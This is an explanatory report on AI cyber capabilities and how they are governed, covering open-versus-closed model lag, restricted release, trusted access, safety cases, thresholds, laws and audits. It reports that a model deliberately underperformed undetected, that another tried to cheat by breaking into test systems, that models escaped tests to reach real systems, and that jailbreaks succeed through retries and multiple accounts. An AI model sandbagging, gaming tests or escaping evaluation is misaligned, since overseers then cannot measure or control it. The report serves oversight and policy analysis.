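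Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for flaw reports, with rules of conduct for the researchers who submit them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise legal protection to people who act in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others, and many other companies build products on the same model.

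Ideas about disclosing flaws in AI models borrow heavily from software security, and they fit imperfectly. A software exploit usually either works or doesn't, whereas a prompt might succeed once in fifty attempts, so a useful report has to state how often the prompt works. Fixes are also less definite. A programmer can add a missing check on an image's size, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one prompt may leave a rewording that still works. If the model is open-weight, people can keep using the old copy whatever the developer does, so no deadline will produce a complete fix.

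Curl's experience also suggests that a channel open to everyone will receive thousands of AI-written reports, which somebody has to check. AI developers can afford to hire people for this, but most volunteer maintainers can't. The shared body would also need its own staff, or reports that affect several companies could wait there while the prompts they describe still work.

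## How long restricted release keeps defenders ahead

Developers restrict the release of a strong model partly to give software makers time to fix flaws. Selected defenders use the model first, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the firms with early access went on to disclose far more flaws than before.

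Restricted release keeps defenders ahead only if the head start lasts longer than the repairs take, safeguards stop attackers from misusing the strong models anyone can buy, and the people whose systems need protection get access to the restricted models. In 2026, each of these conditions held for some organisations but not others.

### How evaluators measure the head start

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks. For each open model, they look for an earlier closed model with similar results and count the time between the two releases as the lag.

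AISI tests models on 70 short exercises, the hardest of which require at least ten years' experience, and gives each model five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The estimate of four to seven months comes from these two age gaps. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

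AISI puts less weight on the longer figure because it has few simulated networks. The results also don't show whether a model stalled on a network because it lacked a particular security skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one score, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that scores 400 points higher than one that solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty should solve about 91% of them. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. The two bodies used largely different tasks, so their agreement is decent evidence that the lag was about four months for short tasks.

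The estimate describes how quickly open models caught up with closed models from before April 2026. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month.

Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek, though the extra attempts wouldn't help much if they all stalled at the same step.

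### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and with the strongest American models of the time.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
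| Flaws on which the model ran code of its choosing | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

(The 76% comes from The Decoder.)

Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of five months. But it completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April, only three months earlier. It was still well short of Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so its lag on that measure was more than three months, though nobody could yet say how much more.

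An attacker can also retry. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, seven independent attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one success. But the 10% estimate comes from one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The practical gap was also smaller than the table suggests. The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An ordinary criminal in July was therefore choosing between a strong model that might refuse and a weaker one that wouldn't. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten exploit-writing tasks.

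The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. If so, safeguards on closed models would also slow their imitators, since nobody can train a copy on answers the original refuses to give. The test scores can't confirm this explanation.

Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence will do little to deter a criminal who already has a copy, though it may deter a company.

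KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to become comparable to the Astra models during 2027. This roughly matches the measured lag of four to seven months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so the lag implies comparable open models between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

*The Defender's Window*, by the consultancy LRQA, estimates that defenders have longer, 12 to 18 months from early 2026, because it also considers how quickly attackers and defenders adopt new tools. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is fair to consider adoption, since attackers don't all switch to a new model on the day it appears.

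### Comparing the lag with repair times

Suppose a developer gives a restricted model to its partners on day 0, and an equally capable open-weight model appears on day 120 or day 210. In the library example, the volunteers took 70 days to publish a fix, the company took another 21 to ship it, and the hospital took 49 more to install it. The whole repair took 140 days from the private report. The table gives the last day on which the restricted model can find a flaw that can still be fully repaired before the open-weight model appears.

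| Case | Days from report to installation | Latest find with a four-month lead | Latest find with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library example | 140 | None | Day 70 |
| Hospital installs the update on the day it ships | 91 | Day 29 | Day 119 |
| Volunteers publish the fix within 30 days | 100 | Day 20 | Day 110 |
| Both improvements | 51 | Day 69 | Day 159 |
| Cloud provider fixes its own service within 30 days | 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 |

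With a four-month lead, the hospital is too late even for a flaw the model finds on the first day. Speeding up either the volunteers or the hospital leaves less than a month for useful searching. The cloud provider has three months because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

The table leaves out the time each flaw waits while others are repaired. Almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although many of the reports were recent. Large companies clear about 10% of their backlog of flaws a month, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. If a company fixes 10% of the remaining flaws each month and no new ones arrive, it will have cleared 34% of its backlog after four months and 52% after seven.

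Some makers used the time well. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone, as Martin reports.

In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). If an organisation reviews its risks once a year, one to three whole lags could pass between reviews.

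### Why the real lead may be shorter

A restricted capability can spread through equally good closed models from rival developers, as well as through open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Mythos Preview appeared. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level exercises, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Resilient Cyber. Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, scoring 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests against 41% for GPT-5.5. But UK AISI and CAISI note that by late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. For some abilities, Anthropic's partners were therefore weeks ahead of ordinary paying customers.

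A more radical claim is that small public models can already find the same flaws. The security firm AISLE tested eight other models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Anthropic had presented as a major discovery by Mythos Preview. Resilient Cyber reports that all eight recognised it, including a small open-weight model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. AISLE concludes that the system built around a model matters more than the model, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it builds such systems.

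AISLE already knew which flaw it wanted the eight models to recognise, so they didn't have to search the whole of FreeBSD. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is faulty. A model that always recognises the faulty one, but also flags 5% of the sound ones, would produce about 500 false alarms. It would still get full marks on a test that showed it only the faulty function, so such a test is weak evidence of how well a model searches.

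AISLE's own record is better evidence. It found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed in a coordinated release in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So a well-designed system using earlier models could already find new flaws in code that experts had examined for years. This doesn't show that a cheap model could do it without AISLE's software and staff.

Once a fix is public, attackers don't need to search for the flaw. ExploitBench reproduces this situation by giving each model both the faulty program and the fix. Kimi K3 still failed to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, but the flaws were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which is an unusually hard target. Resilient Cyber describes an automated system called MOAK that exploited 174 of 178 flaws already known to attackers, using closed models that anyone could pay to use in the spring.

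A hospital's head start on a given flaw may therefore end when the maker publishes the fix. In the library example, the maker does so on day 70, well before the open-weight model arrives, but the hospital doesn't install the update until day 140. Restricted release can help makers find and fix flaws early, but it doesn't give operators more time to install each fix.

### Safeguards on models that anyone can buy

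Once a strong closed model is on sale to the public, its safeguards have to keep attackers from using it. Constantin notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it "Critical" for cyber capability, and that about two weeks later AISI reported that the model, with its safeguards off, could break into Zero Energy.

Safeguards on earlier models sometimes did very little. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker, apparently not very skilled, who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The hacker claimed he had permission, and the models couldn't check. Uren argues that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look the same unless the user's intent is known. Developers have since tightened safeguards, but better filters can't fully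 solve this problem.

Developers can instead check who the user is. Illicit resale undermines this, because the developer vets the person who opened the account while somebody else uses it. When the NCSC announced in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen, it described resold access as one of the routes. Restrictions by nationality have the same weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that they are hard to enforce on individual accounts, and that the state-linked group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used ordinary commercial accounts.

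### Trusted-access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted defenders more access than they give the public, but they select those defenders very differently. LRQA describes the two programmes as they stood in spring 2026.

Anthropic picked the 50 or so members of Project Glasswing without an application form. It reasoned that if rivals would match the model within months, the head start should go to those who could repair the most widely used code.

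OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February and expanded it in April to thousands of verified defenders. Individual security workers prove their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. They can then use OpenAI's existing models with fewer refusals for security work. An invitation-only tier offers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses even less and can analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI argued that giving access only to elite firms would leave hospitals, local governments and small security companies with worse tools.

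A larger programme is more likely to leak. Suppose that each vetted user has a 0.1% chance per year of selling their access, losing it to a thief or misusing it. With 50 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 5%. With 5,000 it is over 99%. A developer running the larger programme has to assume that some accounts will go bad, and needs to be able to spot and close them. (Fifty organisations can of course have thousands of users between them, so Glasswing isn't as safe as the number of members suggests.)

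Identity checks show who someone is, but not that they will behave well. Access to a model also doesn't provide the staff to act on what it finds. A hospital technician who joins OpenAI's programme could use the model to check the hospital's own scripts and settings, but would still have to wait for the scanner manufacturers to fix their software.

### Access that a government can withdraw

Defenders can also lose a model they already rely on. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person, even one working legally in the US, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable, the more widely used model, returned internationally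 on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

Foreign users of Fable therefore lost about 19 days, or around a sixth of a four-month head start. The order was reportedly made because somebody had found a way around the safeguards. If so, the same failure gave attackers a possible way to misuse the model and led to defenders losing access to it.

France's president complained that European governments couldn't build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski think this danger is worse than an ordinary supplier's failure, because a government order could deprive a country of the best defensive tools while attackers kept open-weight models that are almost as strong. They compare the situation with satellite navigation, where the possibility that the US might deny access to GPS helped persuade Europe to build its own system.

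Few countries could do the same with frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access and set up their own computers to run open-weight models for sensitive work, which would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise keeping copies of the weights, since the US or China might restrict future models. An open model some months behind the frontier is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code. But the purpose of a head start is to find flaws that only the strongest models can find, and an open model would be less useful for that.

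### The case for and against selective access

In July, much of the technology industry objected after reports that the US might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking it to base rules on what a model can do and who uses it, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Mozilla and others argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Inspection is particularly important to independent researchers, who can study an open-weight model without asking its developer's permission.

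OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Both sides have a commercial interest. Several of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

The main reply to the objectors is that releasing a model to every defender also gives it to attackers, and the model can't then be recalled. AISI acknowledges the benefits of open weights, including for some of its own safety research, but calls the risk of misuse from highly cyber-capable open-weight models persistent and irreversible. Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders, since they don't have to wait for anyone to write or install a fix.

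Uren considers the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather see governments improve security. Permanent restriction does look hopeless if open models follow within months. He also seems right that ordinary hacking no longer needs the strongest models. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit his view, since they used old weaknesses and common tools. But he wrote a month before the Kimi K3 assessment, in which the best open model still couldn't do what closed models did to a well-protected browser component. Delaying that ability by a few months is worthwhile if makers use the time to repair software that millions of people depend on.

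This favours giving the earliest access to makers whose fixes reach many others automatically, such as browser and phone companies. A hospital group or water company can mostly repair only its own systems. Its need may be just as great, but making it wait a few weeks would do less harm to everyone else. The volunteers behind the document library are a harder case, because many products use their code but they have nobody to deal with the findings. A tested fix from a company with access would help them more than access to the model.

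## Assurance: evidence that safeguards and defences work

When a developer sells a strong model to the public, people mostly have to take its word that the safeguards will stop attackers from using the model. Assurance replaces some of that trust with evidence that others can check. A hospital needs similar evidence about the software it buys, and its patients need it about the hospital. But the evidence for a model is very different from the evidence for a program or an organisation, and goes out of date at a different speed.

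| What needs assurance | Typical evidence | Who checks it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model and its safeguards | Ability tests, attempts to get past the safeguards, a written argument | Mostly the developer, sometimes with invited outsiders | A new way past the safeguards, better supporting software, the next model |
| A piece of software | Proofs, use of a safer programming language, tests | A program that checks the proof, and people who check what it proves | Any change to the code |
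| An organisation's defences | Certificates, audits, risk analyses | Certification bodies and regulators | New equipment, missed updates, faster attackers |

### Cyber thresholds

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In these frameworks, a threshold is the level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards.

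Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cyber security if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

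Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold among its four, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic describes its cyber safeguards separately. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, and vetted security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks.

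| Developer | Cyber threshold | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. Critical: either condition above | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
| Anthropic (July 2026 version) | None | Nothing specific to cyber in this policy |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Stronger security for the model, and a reviewed safety argument before release |

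Anthropic promises an extra risk analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but only for the risks its thresholds cover. No threshold covers hacking, so a large jump in hacking ability alone wouldn't trigger this analysis.

A written threshold still leaves a lot to judgement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September it decided that Astra met the threshold. Experts had watched the model break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system. During a benchmark of recent flaws, the model had also found and used two unreported ones.

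That is impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" such systems, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI seems to have been cautious, since a less cautious company could have read the same evidence as falling just short of the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is also changing the rules.

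Promises to pause development have become weaker. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change means that outsiders can't predict from the policy when Anthropic would hold a model back.

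Inadequate safeguards sometimes delay a model's release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a model in November because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, weren't yet good enough.

### Testing the safeguards

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, safeguards and test results at release. OpenAI's cards draw on two internal documents, a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and senior management then decides.

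Developers test safeguards mainly by attacking them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a safeguard, and red-teamers are people or AI models that search for jailbreaks for the developer. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after three refusals would cut this to about 23%, but an attacker with five accounts could make 15 attempts, raising it to 74%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has further filters behind the model's own refusals. Still, a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the developer detects repeated attempts.

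The skill of the red-teamers also matters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company checked this by comparing the findings of an automated red-teaming system it had built with those of outsiders who had earned bounties for jailbreaks between April and September 2026. Anthropic reported that the system met its goal of doing at least as well as all the participants together. However, the test covered filters for biological weapons. Filtering cyber requests is harder, because a defender and an attacker may send exactly the same request.

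A model with strong cyber abilities could also do harm when nobody asks it to, so developers test for that. OpenAI gave its models very hard exploit-writing tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is good, but 100 tests without an attempt would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested.

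OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions and that it broke fewer safety rules overall. Undetected underperformance is still worrying because every measurement of a model's ability assumes that the model is trying.

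Producing the evidence can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during cyber tests and accessed the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases in July 2026, when it reviewed old test records after OpenAI's incident.

### A short safety case

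A safety case uses explicit arguments to connect a claim about safety to the evidence. It tries to show whether a model is safe enough to release, which a list of test results doesn't do. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

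Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes fairly close. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, several of them with sub-claims, and has a list of ways in which the argument could be wrong. (It also includes a review by Claude, which is odd evidence in a document about whether people can trust Claude.)

A safety case for releasing a cyber-capable model could start from the claim that offering the model to the public with its safeguards on will not noticeably increase serious cyberattacks over the next three months. The table supports this claim with the kinds of evidence OpenAI published for Astra.

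| Argument | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Few attackers can get harmful help from the model | High refusal rate, red-teaming by people and AI models | Someone finds a new jailbreak |
| The developer quickly stops those who do | Filters, monitoring across conversations, closed accounts | Attackers use resold accounts or pass as security testers |
| The model won't attack anyone on its own | No attempts in tests with tempting targets, monitors that halt unauthorised actions | The model recognises tests or evades the monitors |
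| Any remaining help adds little to what attackers already have | Comparisons with rival and open-weight models | The model is well ahead of the others |

The last argument gives almost no support for a model like Astra, because OpenAI had never before put a model at the Critical level. The case therefore depends on the first three. The weakest is probably that the developer quickly stops misuse. A developer knows how many abusive accounts it has closed but not how many it has missed. Closing 1,000 would be an excellent result if there were 1,050 in total, but a poor one if there were 10,000.

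One way to strengthen the argument is to hire people to pose as attackers, using new accounts that the monitoring team doesn't know about, and count how many the team catches. The AI Cyber Challenge used planted flaws in a similar way.

The safeguards also have to fail independently. If the model's refusals and the filters behind them each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when the same requests get past both. Red-teamers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as each part.

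Limiting the claim to three months makes the case easier to defend and gives it an expiry date. The developer should withdraw the case earlier if somebody finds a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests. A more restricted release needs a different case. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, so a case for that release would depend more on vetting and less on refusals.

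### What proofs can guarantee about software

Nobody can prove that a model will refuse every harmful request, partly because nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough. Programmers can prove some things about ordinary software through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input.

In the library example, the specification might be that the program never writes outside the memory it has reserved for an image. If the file stores width and height as 16-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion possible sizes. A proof covers all of them, including those that a test doesn't try.

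The classic example of formal verification is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying it took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. At that rate, verifying a program with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

A proof covers only what the specification includes. If the specification omits who may open a document, even a correct proof won't show that the document is protected from the wrong people. The proof also holds only if the hardware and any unverified code around the program behave as expected. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, which came from errors in assumptions, specifications and tools. They found none in the parts that the proofs covered.

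Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, give a narrower guarantee with much less effort. They prevent a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch. If the document viewer had been written in one, the missing size check would probably have made it stop with an error instead of letting an attacker take control. The guarantee doesn't hold where programmers switch off the protection for speed or call older code, and it doesn't cover mistakes such as a missing permission check. Many of the flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge were in Java programs.

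Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code alone. The number of memory errors also fell sharply.

AI is probably lowering the cost of both methods. A proof checker or a compiler (the tool that turns code into a runnable program) rejects bad work immediately, so an AI model can keep trying until it succeeds. Models now write computer-checked proofs of difficult mathematics. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional committee that AI agents can also rewrite old software in memory-safe languages. He heads an industry-funded body and gave no figures, so his testimony is evidence that the idea is feasible but doesn't show how much it saves.

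Even if AI cut the work needed for proofs by 99%, the program with 10 million lines would still need 230 person-years. People would also have to decide what to prove, and check that a rewritten program does what the old one did. Reviewers rejected over a third of the AI-written fixes that had passed automatic checks, and a rewrite gives a model far more chances to make the same kind of mistake. Small components that many products share are the best place to start. The volunteers' image routine would be a good candidate, if somebody else did the work and stayed to maintain it.

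Once a proof exists, a computer can check it again after each change to the code, so programmers find out before release if it no longer holds. There is no equivalent automatic check for evidence about models and organisations.

### Certificates for organisations

A hospital can't prove that its network is secure, so it shows that it follows recognised practices. In the UK the basic standard is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and protection against malicious software. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the systems. Both certificates last a year.

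The Cyber Assessment Framework is for organisations that provide essential services, such as power, water and healthcare. It sets out the results they should achieve in managing risk, protecting systems, detecting attacks and limiting the damage. An assessor has to judge, for example, whether the organisation would notice an intruder. This is harder to check than whether a firewall is on, but it is better evidence of whether the defences work.

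The UK government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Part of the difference is probably due to who applies, since a firm that seeks a certificate is likely to be more careful in other ways. But the certificate covers the weaknesses that attackers used in autumn 2026, so it is reasonable to think it helps.

The Cyber Essentials patching deadline looks out of date. It gives organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws, but in Rapid7's data most exploitation begins within a week of disclosure. An organisation could therefore meet the standard and still be exposed when attacks are most likely to begin. The hospital in the library example took seven weeks, so it would miss even the 14-day deadline.

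The NCSC says that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. Such analyses depend on estimates of how likely a break-in is, which can change. Suppose a hospital estimated in 2025 that attackers had a 1% chance per year of breaking in through an old scanner, and that a break-in would cost £2 million. The expected loss was £20,000 a year, so the hospital decided against spending £50,000 a year to isolate the scanner. If cheaper attacks raise the chance to 5%, with no change at the hospital, the expected loss becomes £100,000 a year and the decision should change.

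KBY Technologies suggests that IT teams measure the time between a fix's release and its installation on their internet-facing systems. A hospital can update this figure every week, so it usefully supplements a certificate that may be eleven months old.

### Legal duties on AI developers

Laws now require some of the evidence that developers used to publish voluntarily. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

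The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to meet those duties.

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Regular outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers | 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours | None |
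| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states | – | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Assess and reduce severe risks, including cyber attacks; report on each model before release | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The American laws mostly let developers write the standards they must follow. GovAI points out that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on voluntary company frameworks. A developer with a vague framework may therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework, and an auditor who checks only for compliance would favour the developer with the vague one.

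SB 53, as California enacted it, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal group that directed a model step by step could therefore do the same damage without meeting the definition. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people stepped in at only a few points, so lawyers could argue about whether such a case involves meaningful human oversight.

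Developers are responding with separate legal documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary called for in the EU code. Anthropic likewise covers the terms of SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. To learn what a developer has promised about cyber risk, a reader may need to compare several documents with different definitions.

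### Whether yearly audits can keep up

If an auditor examines a model's abilities once a year, the results will be badly out of date for much of that year. After a check, the best models become able to complete longer tasks, and the table shows how much longer under each of AISI's two estimates of the doubling time.

| Time since the check | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
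|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who finished in March would have examined none of them. Across these releases, the models went from failing every attempt at Zero Energy to passing every one.

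But an audit can examine the developer's practices instead of a model's ability. It can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, gave the monitoring team enough staff, and reported incidents on time. These practices change more slowly than models do. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of this kind about once a year, which covers whether it followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe. The Illinois audits could be valuable in the same way, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence about a model released afterwards.

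More frequent checks can also make testing less thorough. In 2024 Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing. Continuous monitoring is also expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

Event-triggered checks are a good compromise because they focus effort where something has changed. Sensible triggers include a new model, a large jump in a test score, a change to the safeguards, a serious jailbreak and a security incident. Under the EU code, developers already agree to run lighter tests at set points during development and to update a model's report when they have reason to think its argument no longer holds. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August shows that a company can act on such a trigger within a day.

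OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release. This would help, but the models that broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in the summer did their damage while the developers were still testing them. Evaluation before release comes too late to prevent such damage, so large training runs and new internal uses should also trigger evaluations.

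Triggers also depend on somebody noticing the event, which usually only the developer can do. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old records, and no alert had flagged them at the time. Outsiders working inside the company could make such failures harder to miss. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot with four groups.

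A yearly audit would still be useful alongside these checks. An auditor could take a random sample of the year's test records, look for incidents that should have triggered a check, and count how many the developer had missed.

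## How outside experts examine models they cannot freely use

What outside experts can find out about a model depends heavily on the access its developer allows. An auditor can sample the developer's test records only if the developer provides them, and most outsiders get far less than that. Some can only read what the developer publishes, while others can query the model, search internal logs or work with the model's parameters.

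### Degrees of access

| Access | A cyber claim it can check | A cyber claim it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents only | The developer's stated evidence meets its own written threshold | The tests happened as described |
| Ordinary queries | The model on sale refuses to write an exploit for a known flaw | The model couldn't write one if its safeguards failed |
| Queries with safeguards off | The model can take over a simulated network | The developer would catch a customer who tried this on a real one |
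| Internal records and staff | Staff noticed a dangerous incident within a day | The model would behave the same way in a situation that hasn't come up |
| Parameters | A little extra training removes the model's refusals | Few customers have misused the model |

An expert can have one kind of access without the others. The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in read thousands of internal records but could not query the main model involved.

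Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, because most audits of leading models had relied on queries alone. An auditor who has a model's parameters can calculate how small changes to a prompt alter the model's answer, and so find prompts that get past its refusals much faster than by trial and error. The auditor can also study what happens inside the model, or train it further and see what changes.

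Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in an exploit-writing test. An auditor who can only query the model may not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or is holding back. If the auditor can train it briefly on a few similar tasks and it then solves 30 of the 50, it probably had most of the ability already. This matters for a model like Astra, which could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to.

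Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see a developer's code, training data and internal test results, which would help them decide what to test. They want auditors to state what access they had, because a finding of no serious problems means little if the auditor could only use the public version.

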